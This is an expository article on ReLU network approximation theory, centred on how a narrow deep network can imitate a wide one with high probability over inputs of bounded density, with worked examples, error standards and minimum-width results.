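# Approximating a neural network only on its data distribution: high-probability guarantees under bounded density

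## Wide networks, narrow networks and the question of imitation

A neural network is a function that a computer evaluates in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple fixed function to each sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs suit some task. Approximation theory mostly leaves training aside and studies what a network of a given shape can compute, exactly or nearly, and how big it has to be. One problem in the field is whether a second network of a quite different shape can reproduce the outputs of an existing network, such as a trained one, and on which inputs.

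### ReLU networks

The networks in question all use the same fixed function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max\{0,z\}$, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, define a network of depth $L$, acting on an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates, layer by layer:

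$$h^{(1)}=\sigma(W^{(1)}x+b^{(1)})$$

$$h^{(i)}=\sigma(W^{(i)}h^{(i-1)}+b^{(i)}),\quad i=2,\dots,L-1$$

$$\mathcal N(x)=W^{(L)}h^{(L-1)}+b^{(L)}$$

The entries of the matrices $W^{(i)}$ are the weights, and the entries of the vectors $b^{(i)}$ are the biases. The ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, and each coordinate of $h^{(i)}$ is one neuron. The last layer has no ReLU, so the output can be negative.

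Depth, written $L$, is the number of layers, including the output layer. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, count only the layers before the output, so their depths are smaller by one. Width, written $n$, is the largest number of neurons in any layer, or $d$ if that is larger. A layer that connects $n$ neurons to $n$ others has $n^2$ weights and $n$ biases, so the whole network has at most about $n^2L$ parameters. A network of width 1,000 and depth 10 can have roughly ten million. Vardi and colleagues include weights that are zero in this count, but some earlier papers left them out.

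A very small network, which Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, used as a building block, shows the formula at work. It has one input $z$ and computes

$$f(z)=\sigma\big(2\sigma(z)-4\sigma(z-\tfrac12)\big).$$

Two neurons look at the input directly, and a third combines them with weights 2 and −4.

| $z$ | $\sigma(z)$ | $\sigma(z-\frac12)$ | weighted sum | $f(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
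| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The graph is a triangle that rises from 0 to 1 at $z=\frac12$ and falls back to 0 at $z=1$. The outer ReLU has no effect between 0 and 1, so a network of width 2 and depth 2, with seven parameters, is enough to compute $f$ on that interval.

The simplest way to see the benefit of depth is to feed the output of $f$ into a second copy of $f$. At $z=\frac14$, the first copy gives $\frac12$ and the second turns that into 1. The result is 0 at $z=\frac12$ and 1 again at $z=\frac34$, so the two copies together produce two peaks. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks, so $k$ copies produce $2^{k-1}$ peaks, while the number of neurons grows only in proportion to $k$.

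The steepness of a network also matters, because it determines how much a small error in the input can grow. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number $K$ such that moving the input by a distance $r$ never moves the output by more than $Kr$. The ReLU has constant 1, and the constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants (reviewed in Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). The triangle has constant 2, and a chain of $k$ triangles has constant $2^k$, which equals the product of their constants.

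Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method works for every network. According to *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026), a product of layer norms gives a computable upper bound for ReLU networks. One such norm is the spectral norm, the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The product is usually larger than the true constant. For the depth-2 form of the triangle, the two spectral norms are $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt{20}$, and their product is about 6.3, three times the true value.

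Vardi and colleagues use an even rougher estimate. If every weight lies between $-B$ and $B$, a layer of width $n$ stretches distances by a factor of at most about $nB$, and $L$ layers by at most about $(nB)^L$. With $n=2$, $B=4$ and $L=2$, the estimate for the triangle is 64. Such a loose estimate would ruin many arguments, but it enlarges their second network comparatively little, because that network's size depends on the logarithm of the estimate.

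### Inputs and their density

If every coordinate of the input lies between $-A$ and $A$, the possible inputs fill the cube $[-A,A]^d$. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a point in a cube of dimension 784. Most points in that cube look like static, and real pictures are spread unevenly through it. A data distribution describes this unevenness by assigning a probability to each region of the cube.

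Many distributions have a density $p$, which is probability per unit of volume. The probability of a region is the integral of $p$ over it. A density can be far larger than 1 because it is not itself a probability.

In one dimension, for example, the uniform distribution on $[-1,1]$ has density $\frac12$ everywhere. If 90% of the probability is instead spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 0.01, and the other 10% evenly over the rest, the density is $0.9/0.01=90$ on the short interval and about 0.05 elsewhere. A stretch of length 0.001 inside the short interval then has probability 9%, compared with 0.05% under the uniform distribution. If the same 90% were on an interval a hundred times shorter, the density there would be 9,000.

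If the data density is at most $\beta$, a region of volume $v$ has probability at most $\beta v$. In the example, $\beta=90$. A network that fails only on a region of tiny volume therefore rarely fails on data, though the bound on how often it fails grows with $\beta$.

### Approximating a class and imitating one network

We call the fixed network the target, $\mathcal N_0$, and the network meant to reproduce its outputs the surrogate, $\mathcal N$. There are practical reasons to want a surrogate. Wang, Wang and Ziyin (2026), in *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that engineers can reduce the weights of large language models to four bits each, narrow their matrices or drop layers, and still keep most of the models' abilities. In distillation, engineers train a small "student" network to copy the function of a larger "teacher". These successes suggest that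 the function a wide network has learned may have a much smaller representation.

The oldest theorems on what networks can express concern a different task, approximating continuous functions. A family of networks has the universal approximation property if, for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every error $\varepsilon>0$, some network in the family stays within $\varepsilon$ of the function throughout the region. Versions exist for other classes of functions and other measures of error. Around 1989, several groups proved that networks with a single layer before the output have this property if they can be as wide as necessary.

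The width can be enormous. Mukherjee and Talukdar give a simple one-dimensional case, using neurons that jump from 0 to 1 in place of ReLUs. To approximate a function with Lipschitz constant $K$ on $[0,1]$ to within $\varepsilon$, they divide the interval into about $K/\varepsilon$ pieces and use one neuron to adjust the height at the start of each. The analogous argument in $d$ dimensions uses about $(1/\delta)^d$ cells of side $\delta$, so ten cells along each axis in ten dimensions makes ten billion cells.

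A network can also be narrow if it is deep enough. Lu, Pu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks*, proved that ReLU networks of width $d+4$ can approximate any integrable function on $d$-dimensional space, with the error measured by the integral of the absolute difference. Their network is a chain of blocks, each of which has $4d+1$ layers and handles one small box. In every layer, $d$ neurons pass the input along, two store the positive and negative parts of the running total, and the last two work out whether the input lies in the current box. This construction needs at least as many boxes as the shallow one, so the network's depth grows with the number of boxes, as the shallow network's width did.

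*An in-depth look at approximation via deep and narrow neural networks* (Dommel and Wegner, 2025) revisits Hanin and Sellke's 2017 result that ReLU networks with input dimension $d$ can approximate every continuous function uniformly on bounded regions exactly when their width is at least $d+1$. At smaller widths, some continuous functions cannot be approximated this way at any depth. Here, "narrow" will therefore mean a width proportional to $d$, regardless of the target network's width.

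Imitation starts with more information, because the target is a single network of known size that about $n^2L$ numbers describe completely. It is therefore natural to compare a surrogate's size with $n$ and $L$. Universal approximation theorems apply to the target, since a ReLU network computes a continuous function, but they make no use of this short description. Vardi and colleagues observe that all earlier universal approximation results for deep, narrow networks need a depth exponential in the input dimension $d$. For a target with a hundred inputs and a few thousand parameters, such a surrogate would be far larger than the target itself.

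How much the short description helps depends on the kind of network. Wang and colleagues also imitate one fixed teacher, but they keep its depth and shrink its width. For each layer, they match the derivatives of its contribution, up to some order $k$, at a single input. This takes at most $\binom{d+k}{d}$ of the original neurons, a bound that does not depend directly on the layer's width. The bound is 66 for $d=2$ and $k=10$ but 308,505 for $d=784$ and $k=2$, so the method suits low-dimensional data. Their theorem gives agreement on every input in a bounded region. It requires an activation function with a convergent Taylor series, which excludes the ReLU because of its corner at zero.

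### The question of 2017

By 2017 several results had shown that a shallower network can need far more neurons to approximate a deep one. Telgarsky composed triangle functions to build networks of constant width and about $k^3$ layers that no $k$-layer network can approximate unless it has about $2^k$ neurons. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found small three-layer networks that a two-layer network can approximate only if its width is exponential in the input dimension $d$.

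Whether the same held with the roles exchanged was an open question, and the theorems about depth do not settle it. Lu and colleagues formally asked whether there is a wide, shallow network that no narrow network can imitate unless it is extremely deep. If imitating some wide networks required an exponential increase in size, width and depth would be equally powerful, at least in theory. If a polynomial increase always sufficed, depth would be more valuable than width.

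They could prove only a polynomial lower bound on the size a narrow network needs to approximate a wide one. For every whole number $k\ge d+4$, there is a target network of width $2k^2$ and depth 3 that networks of width at most $k^{3/2}$ and depth at most $k+2$ cannot approximate to arbitrary accuracy if their weights stay below a fixed bound. For $k=100$, the target has width 20,000, and no network within the weight bound can approximate it to arbitrary accuracy with width at most 1,000 and depth at most 102. The size needed could still be exponential, or a narrow network of modest size could be enough. Their experiments on small networks suggested that a modest size is enough, but a proof either way seemed to them out of reach, and they left the question open.

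Vardi and colleagues settled this question for ReLU networks in 2022. Informally, a network of width proportional to $d$, with about $L$ times as many parameters as the target apart from logarithmic factors, can imitate any ReLU network to any desired accuracy, with high probability over the inputs. The surrogate is narrow, but it has more parameters than the target and far more layers.

That answer holds only with high probability over the inputs. The theorem assumes that inputs are drawn from a distribution on the cube whose density is bounded by some constant $\beta$. For such an input, the two outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and whoever builds the surrogate can choose arbitrarily small positive values for $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The theorem does not bound the difference on the remaining inputs. How far the surrogate can stand in for the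 target depends on where those inputs lie and whether anyone will feed them to it.

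## Agreement everywhere, on average and with high probability

Unlike Vardi and colleagues' theorem, other results about narrow networks promise a small average error, or a small error on every input. A network can meet one of these standards while failing another badly. All of them concern the gap between the two outputs on an input $x$ in the cube,

$$D(x)=|\mathcal N(x)-\mathcal N_0(x)|.$$

| Standard | Condition |
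|---|---|
| exact agreement | $D(x)=0$ for every $x$ in the cube |
| uniform agreement within $\varepsilon$ | $D(x)\le\varepsilon$ for every $x$ in the cube |
| $L^p$ agreement within $\eta$ | $\big(\mathbb E[D(x)^p]\big)^{1/p}\le\eta$ |
| high-probability agreement $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ | $\Pr(D(x)\le\varepsilon)\ge 1-\delta$ |

The average $\mathbb E$ and the probability $\Pr$ are over inputs drawn from the data distribution, and $p$ is at least 1. The $L^p$ error is the mean absolute error for $p=1$ and the square root of the mean squared error, which training often minimises, for $p=2$. A larger $p$ gives more weight to large gaps. The inputs on which $D(x)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ form the exceptional set of a high-probability guarantee.

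Exact agreement is uniform agreement with $\varepsilon=0$. Uniform agreement within $\varepsilon$ implies that every $L^p$ error is at most $\varepsilon$, since an average cannot exceed the largest value. It also implies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ agreement for every $\delta \ge 0$.

The case $\delta=0$ is slightly weaker than uniform agreement. ReLU networks are continuous, so if $D$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ at one point, it exceeds $\varepsilon$ in a small ball around that point. Agreement $(\varepsilon,0)$ rules this out wherever such a ball has positive probability. So $D$ is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere that data can fall, but it can exceed $\varepsilon$ elsewhere in the cube.

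### Converting one guarantee into another

An average guarantee always yields a high-probability one. Suppose the $L^p$ error is at most $\eta$. Every input with $D(x)>\varepsilon$ adds more than $\varepsilon^p$ to the average, weighted by its probability, so

$$\varepsilon^p\,\Pr(D(x)>\varepsilon)\le\mathbb E[D(x)^p]\le\eta^p,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \Pr(D(x)>\varepsilon)\le(\eta/\varepsilon)^p.$$

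This is Markov's inequality, a standard tool of probability theory.

The opposite conversion needs a ceiling on the outputs. A continuous function on a closed cube is bounded, so the target's outputs lie between $-M$ and $M$ for some $M$. One more layer with two neurons clips the surrogate's output $y$ to the same range:

$$\sigma(y+M)-\sigma(y-M)-M.$$

This expression equals $y$ inside the range, $M$ above it and $-M$ below it. Clipping never increases $D$, because it only moves outputs towards the interval that contains the target's. After clipping, $D$ is at most $2M$ everywhere. If the networks agree $(\varepsilon,\delta)$, the exceptional inputs add at most $\delta(2M)^p$ to the average and the others at most $\varepsilon^p$, so the $L^p$ error is at most

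$$\big(\varepsilon^p+\delta(2M)^p\big)^{1/p}.$$

With $M=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.0001$, one input in ten thousand is exceptional. The bound is 0.0102 for $p=1$, 0.0224 for $p=2$ and about 0.80 for $p=10$, compared with a largest possible gap of 2. It grows with $p$ because higher powers give more weight to the rare large errors.

Converting the $L^2$ bound back to a high-probability guarantee gives a much weaker result than the original. From an $L^2$ error of 0.0224, Markov's inequality shows that the gap exceeds 0.1 on at most 5% of inputs, while the original guarantee allowed a gap above 0.01 on at most 0.01% of them. At the original tolerance of 0.01, the inequality only bounds the probability by 5, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1.

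Vardi and colleagues' theorem allows any positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, so with clipping it also gives surrogates with arbitrarily small $L^p$ error for any finite $p$, but it does not give uniform agreement.

### A spike that almost no input meets

A simple example shows why. Start with a perfect copy of the target and add a spike, using Telgarsky's triangle function $f$:

$$\mathcal N(x)=\mathcal N_0(x)+h\,f\!\left(\frac{x_1-a}{w}\right).$$

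The result is again a ReLU network, with a few more neurons per layer. It differs from the target only in the slab where the first coordinate $x_1$ lies between $a$ and $a+w$. If the data have a density, we can choose $a$ and $w$ so that the slab has probability exactly $\delta$. The two networks are then equal with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is $(0,\delta)$ agreement. In the middle of the slab they differ by $h$, which can be any number.

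When $x_1$ is uniformly distributed, the $L^p$ error of the spike is $h\,(\delta/(p+1))^{1/p}$. With $\delta=0.0001$ and $h=1{,}000$, the mean absolute error is 0.05 and the root mean square error is 5.8. Raising $h$ makes both arbitrarily large, which is why the conversion above needed clipping. With $h=1$ and a shrinking $\delta$, the $L^p$ error goes to zero for every finite $p$ while the worst error stays at 1, so a small average error does not imply uniform agreement either. The sides of the spike have slope $2h/w$, so limiting how steep both networks can be is one way to strengthen the guarantee.

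A region of failure is unavoidable when a continuous network approximates a function that jumps, such as a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, because the network must be wrong by about $\frac12$ somewhere near the jump. Mukherjee and Talukdar recount a 1989 theorem by George Cybenko about functions with finitely many values. For every $\varepsilon$, a network with one hidden layer comes within $\varepsilon$ of such a function on a part of the unit cube with volume at least $1-\varepsilon$, which is $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ agreement under the uniform distribution. Vardi and colleagues' target has no jumps, but their construction of the surrogate rounds numbers, which creates an exceptional set.

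### The same standard in model extraction

In model extraction, an attacker reconstructs a secret network from its answers to chosen inputs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, define two models $f$ and $g$ as $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set $S$ if

$$\Pr_{x\in S}\big[|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon\big]\ge1-\delta.$$

This definition has the same form as high-probability agreement, but it specifies a set $S$ without a distribution on it. In the experiments, $S$ is the whole unit cube. For a network that takes pictures as input, most points in that cube look like static, so a small $\delta$ over the cube is weak evidence of agreement on real pictures.

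Their results also show how much a tiny $\delta$ can change the error. For one extracted network with 1,110 parameters, they report an $\varepsilon$ of $2^{-31.7}$ when the error may exceed $\varepsilon$ on one input in a billion, and $2^{-23.4}$, about 300 times as much, when it may not exceed $\varepsilon$ on any input. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026), which uses the same definition but writes $\xi$ for $\delta$, describes the figure for $\delta=0$ as an upper bound on the worst error, so the true factor may be smaller.

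*Navigating the Deep* (2025) adapts the definition by dividing the gap by the target's output, which makes the error relative. It also puts "for all $x$ in $S$" before the probability. Read literally, this fixes the input, so a comparison of two given models involves nothing random. The probability is presumably still meant to be over $x$, but the wording mixes a claim about every input in $S$ with a claim about a randomly drawn input.

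### Random inputs and random surrogates

"With high probability" can refer to the input, meaning that a fixed surrogate fails on only a small share of inputs, as in Vardi and colleagues' theorem. The phrase can also refer to random choices made while building the surrogate, in which case most of the surrogates the procedure might produce are right on a given input.

Suppose a target network computes $\sigma(x_1)+\dots+\sigma(x_{1000})$, and someone builds a surrogate by deleting ten of its 1,000 neurons at random. On an input with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, the target outputs 1, and so does the surrogate unless the neuron for that coordinate was deleted. The surrogate is therefore right with probability 99% on each of the 1,000 inputs of this form, but every surrogate the procedure can produce is wrong on ten of them.

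Suppose a random construction succeeds on each fixed input with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then, averaged over inputs, a random surrogate fails with probability at most $\delta$. Some surrogate must therefore have an exceptional set (the inputs on which it fails) of probability at most $\delta$. By Markov's inequality, the chance of building a surrogate whose exceptional set has probability above $\sqrt\delta$ is at most $\sqrt\delta$. For example, with $\delta=0.0001$, at least 99% of the surrogates fail on at most 1% of inputs. The argument does not work in reverse, because a fixed surrogate that is wrong on an input is wrong every time it runs on that input.

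In *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators*, Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie (2026) reject random subsampling of neurons because the random draws that succeed differ from input to input, and there may be no draw that succeeds on all inputs at once. They want uniform agreement, so they use the weak regularity lemma, a theorem about large graphs.

They treat neurons as the nodes of a graph and weights as its edges. The lemma sorts the nodes into groups and replaces the weights between two groups with one common value. This changes the total weight between any two sets of nodes only slightly relative to the size of the graph, and the number of groups depends on the accuracy, not on the size of the graph. The result is a surrogate of the same depth as the target that stays within $\varepsilon$ of it on the whole unit cube, and whose width does not depend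 on the target's.

The theorem covers only strongly dense networks, in which no weight exceeds a fixed bound and each neuron scales down its weighted sum in proportion to the size of the network, so a few neurons can never dominate. For depth 2, one output, a weight bound of 4 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula for the guaranteed width gives more than $2^{200{,}000{,}000}$ neurons. The paper uses the result to show that such networks eventually stop gaining from extra width, but nobody could build a surrogate that large.

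### How narrow a network can be under each standard

The choice between average and uniform error also affects the smallest width at which networks can approximate every function. The theorems on this question allow any depth and count only hidden neurons toward the width. Their average error is an integral over volume instead of an expectation over the data. If the data density is at most $\beta$, then $\mathbb E[D(x)^p]$ is at most $\beta$ times the integral of $D(x)^p$ over volume, so making that integral small enough also makes the error on the data small.

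Park, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, showed that the minimum width for $L^p$ approximation over the whole of space by ReLU networks with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs is $\max\{d_{\text{in}}+1,d_{\text{out}}\}$. Kim, Min and Park (2023), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation Using ReLU Networks on Compact Domain*, proved that the minimum on a cube is $\max\{d_{\text{in}},d_{\text{out}},2\}$.

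Park and colleagues' construction encodes the whole input as a single number. An encoder rounds each coordinate down to a few binary digits and concatenates the digits. With two digits each, the coordinates of the input (0.3, 0.8) become 0.01 and 0.11 in binary, and the code is 0.0111. Further layers turn this code into a code for the desired output and then decode it. Rounding is a step function, and a ReLU network can only replace each jump with a steep ramp. On the ramps the code is wrong, and the output may be far off. The ramps can be arbitrarily thin, though, so the $L^p$ error can still be tiny. When Park and colleagues also allowed neurons that jump from 0 to 1, the ramps disappeared and the same width gave uniform approximation.

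With ReLUs alone, a network with one input and two outputs needs only width 2 for $L^p$ approximation but width 3 for uniform approximation. The proof is mostly geometric. As the input runs from 0 to 1, the two outputs trace a curve in the plane, and each layer of a width-2 network maps one plane curve to another. Up to a change of coordinates, a ReLU layer fixes the points of a wedge-shaped region and moves all other points onto the region's edge. A layer therefore cannot move a point from inside a closed loop to outside it. The point either stays where it is, still enclosed, or lands on the loop. Once two points of the curve coincide, they still coincide after every later layer.

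The target curve's first stretch ends at the centre of a rectangular box, and its last stretch enters the box on either side of that centre. Outside the box, the first stretch winds far enough around to have parts on both sides of any line through the box. Suppose a width-2 network came within 1/100 of this curve. The last layer that changes anything inside the box would leave the whole curve on one side of some line through the box, so later layers would still have to move outer parts of the first stretch across that line. By then, the last stretch and the box would enclose those parts. Moving them would press them onto the last stretch, merging outputs that should be far apart, or onto the box, which later layers must leave unchanged. A third neuron adds a dimension, so one part of the curve can pass over another.

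At width 2, an $L^p$ approximation gets around the obstacle by being badly wrong on a very small interval. *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation* (Cai, 2022) allows the same kind of deviation in a similar construction. It also proves that no activation function brings the minimum width below $\max\{d_{\text{in}},d_{\text{out}}\}$ for either uniform or $L^p$ approximation.

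For uniform approximation with ReLUs, the exact minimum width is not known in general. Kim and colleagues' lower bound is $d_{\text{out}}+1$ when $d_{\text{in}}<d_{\text{out}}\le 2d_{\text{in}}$. Hanin and Sellke's upper bound is $d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}}$. *Minimum Width for Deep, Narrow MLP* (Hwang, 2023) gives another upper bound, $\max\{2d_{\text{in}}+1,d_{\text{out}}\}+1$. Together the results give the following minimum widths for ReLU networks on a cube.

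| Inputs | Outputs | $L^p$ | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d\ge2$ | 1 | $d$ | $d+1$ |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 or 6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 or 1,001 |

More is known for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. Li, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Width of Leaky-ReLU Neural Networks for Uniform Universal Approximation*, reduced finding its minimum width to a problem in topology. They showed that this width equals the smallest number of dimensions in which smooth, reversible deformations of space, with a linear map before and after, can approximate every continuous function. Hwang reached the same reduction and showed that $\max\{2d_{\text{in}}+1,d_{\text{out}}\}$ dimensions are enough.

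An earlier minimum-width formula by Li and colleagues, which Mukherjee and Talukdar repeat in their 2026 survey, contradicts a lower bound proved by Kim and colleagues. The formula gives $\max\{d_{\text{in}}+1,d_{\text{out}}\}$, plus one if $d_{\text{out}}=d_{\text{in}}+1$. For two inputs and four outputs, it gives a width of 4, but the lower bound is 5. Hwang pointed out the contradiction, and the revised paper by Li and colleagues gives no closed formula for the topological quantity.

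Recent work has mostly extended these results to other activation functions. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions*, determined the minimum width for $L^p$ approximation on the cube for a broad class of activations that includes the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. For uniform approximation, Rochau, Chan and Gottschalk (2024), in *New advances in universal approximation with neural networks of minimal width*, showed that monotone Lipschitz activations need width $d_{\text{in}}+1$ whenever there are no more outputs than inputs. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) proves the single-output case without the Lipschitz condition. Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*, showed that the minimum width for uniform approximation is exactly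 $2d_{\text{in}}+1$ for two smoother relatives of the ReLU when there are twice as many outputs as inputs.

For a target with a single output, then, uniform approximation takes one extra neuron per layer. The exponential depth of the general constructions, not their width, keeps Vardi and colleagues from achieving uniform agreement.

### What training finds at widths n and n + 1

Dommel and Wegner tested both sides of this threshold by training networks on the function that Hanin and Sellke had used to prove it. With $n$ inputs, the function is $\sum_i(x_i-\frac12)^2$ on a ball of radius $\frac12$, where it rises from 0 at the centre to $\frac14$ at the edge. No ReLU network of width $n$ can come within $\frac1{16}$ of it everywhere. A network that always outputs $\frac18$ has a maximum error of $\frac18$.

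They trained ten networks for each depth to minimise the mean squared error, and recorded the largest error on the training points (7,668 points for two inputs and 100,000 for five). The largest errors at width $n$ were as follows.

| Inputs and width | Layers before the output | Best network | Average | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1274 | 0.1450 | 0.1940 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1262 | 0.1364 | 0.1602 |
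| 2 | 8 | 0.1251 | 0.1313 | 0.1404 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1407 | 0.1602 | 0.1887 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.1305 | 0.1520 | 0.1868 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.1715 | 0.1776 | 0.1824 |

At width $n$, no network beat the constant $\frac18$, which suggests that the true limit at this width is $\frac18$ rather than the proven $\frac1{16}$. At width $n+1$, with twice as many passes through the data, the best networks clearly beat $\frac18$. The average network barely beat it, and only with two inputs and eight layers. With five inputs, twenty layers again did worse than one layer.

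In the experiments, a lower worst-case error did not always come with a lower mean squared error. Among the networks with two inputs and one layer, the one with the lowest worst-case error (0.1274) had a mean squared error of 0.0045, while the one with the highest (0.1940) had a mean squared error of 0.0036. By Kim and colleagues' theorem, networks of width 2 can make the mean squared error arbitrarily small. Training came nowhere near that. For comparison, the constant $\frac18$ has a mean squared error of 0.0051.

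Many neurons were dead, meaning they output zero on every input, and gradient-based training cannot revive them. In most of the networks with five inputs and twenty layers, the whole last layer was dead and the output was constant. Training could only adjust that constant, which settled near $\frac3{16}$. Most of the volume of a five-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, where the function is near $\frac14$, so moving the constant from $\frac18$ to $\frac3{16}$ cuts the mean squared error from 0.0057 to 0.0029. It also raises the worst error, at the centre of the ball, from 0.125 to 0.1875.

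## How a narrow network imitates a wide one

Vardi and colleagues build the surrogate from the target's weights, without training it. The surrogate packs all the numbers in one layer of the target into a single long number, then does the target's arithmetic on the digits of that number, one weight at a time. This turns the work that a wide layer does all at once into a long sequence of small steps that a few neurons can carry out.

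### The theorem

The theorem uses the following symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $d$ | number of inputs |
| $A$ | every coordinate of the input lies between $-A$ and $A$ |
| $n$, $L$ | width and depth of the target, with $n\ge d$ |
| $B$ | every weight and bias of the target lies between $-B$ and $B$ |
| $\beta$ | the density bound |
| $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ | the allowed error, and the allowed probability of exceeding it |

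Here $A$ and $B$ are positive whole numbers. For every such target $\mathcal N_0$, every distribution on the cube with density at most $\beta$, and all positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a surrogate $\mathcal N$ of width $\max\{5d,10\}$ and depth

$$O\big(n^2L^2\log(ABn/\varepsilon)\big)$$

such that

$$\Pr\big(|\mathcal N(x)-\mathcal N_0(x)|\le\varepsilon\big)>1-\delta.$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ omits a constant factor that does not depend on any of the symbols. The number of parameters has the same order as the depth because the surrogate has width $5d$ only in the short first part that encodes the input. After that, its width is at most 10 for any number of inputs, so each layer adds a constant number of parameters.

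The width, depth and number of parameters do not depend on $\beta$ or $\delta$. A stricter $\delta$ or a more concentrated distribution only makes some of the weights larger.

### Packing numbers and reading them back

The encoder packs the inputs as Park and colleagues' encoder does, by joining their leading binary digits. For example, suppose it keeps three digits each of $x_1=0.4$ and $x_2=0.7$. Since $8\times0.4=3.2$ and $8\times0.7=5.6$, rounding down gives 3 and 5, or 011 and 101 in binary. The packed number is 011101, which is $8\times3+5=29$.

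Telgarsky's triangle function $f$ reads the digits back. Write $f^k$ for a chain of $k$ copies of $f$. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gives a formula for the chain. If $x=(m+r)/2^{k-1}$, where $m$ is a whole number and $0\le r<1$, then

$$f^k(x)=\begin{cases}2r & r\le\tfrac12\\ 2(1-r) & r>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

The $k$-th binary digit of $x$ is 1 when $r$ is at least $\frac12$ and 0 otherwise. The digit is therefore 0 where the graph of $f^k$ rises and 1 where it falls.

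A network can find out whether the graph rises or falls by evaluating $f^k$ at two nearby points. For a whole number $y$ with $N$ binary digits, the $k$-th digit from the left is

$$2^{N+2-k}\,\sigma\!\left(f^k\!\Big(\frac{y+\frac14}{2^N}\Big)-f^k\!\Big(\frac{y+\frac12}{2^N}\Big)\right).$$

The slope of $f^k$ is $\pm 2^k$, and the two points are $2^{-N-2}$ apart, so the difference is $2^{k-N-2}$ where the graph falls and $-2^{k-N-2}$ where it rises. The ReLU turns the negative difference into 0, and the factor in front scales the positive one to 1. For $y=29$ and $N=6$, the calculation is as follows.

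| $k$ | $f^k(29.25/64)$ | $f^k(29.5/64)$ | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9141 | 0.9219 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1719 | 0.1563 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3438 | 0.3125 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 0.6250 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6250 | 0.7500 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.7500 | 0.5000 | 1 |

Each row comes from applying $f$ to the row above, so each additional digit needs the same small number of layers and no extra width.

Bit extraction is older than this theorem. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) traces it to proofs about the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of networks can label in every possible way. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) cites a 1998 theorem by Peter Bartlett and colleagues as one origin, and gives a version that handles $D$ digits with at most $1+4D$ hidden layers of width at most 20. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural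 networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) processes digits in groups instead of one at a time, which trades depth for width, in networks that store a list of labelled points.

### One neuron at a time

Suppose the first layer of the target has the two neurons

$$\sigma(1.3x_1-0.4x_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma(x_2-0.5x_1).$$

The surrogate works with whole numbers, so its builder also multiplies the absolute value of each weight by 8 and rounds down, keeping the sign separately. The weights 1.3 and 0.4 become 10 and 3, and the weights 1 and 0.5 become 8 and 4.

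To compute the first neuron, the surrogate reads the packed number 011101 from left to right, doubling a running value before adding each digit. The digits 0, 1, 1 produce the values 0, 1 and 3. At the end of this block, the surrogate multiplies 3 by the weight 10, adds the result to a total for positive weights, and resets the running value to zero. The next block, 101, gives 5. Its weight is negative, so the surrogate adds $3\times5=15$ to a separate total for negative weights. It keeps two totals because a single ReLU neuron cannot output a negative number. The first neuron's output is $\sigma(30-15)=15$.

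The surrogate then starts again at the left of the packed number to compute the second neuron's output, $\sigma(40-12)=28$. The inputs and weights were both multiplied by 8, so these results are in units of $\frac1{64}$. The two outputs are therefore 0.234 and 0.4375, while the target's neurons output 0.24 and 0.5.

The number 28 needs five binary digits, so it does not fit in a block of three. The construction therefore gives each number a block of $c$ digits, where $c$ is more than twice $c_0$, the number of digits kept from each input. With $c=6$, the packed results are 001111 and 011100. Another subnetwork drops the last three digits of each block, which leaves 000001 and 000011 when written as six-digit blocks. These represent $\frac18$ and $\frac38$ in units of $\frac18$, so the next layer receives its inputs in the same format as the first.

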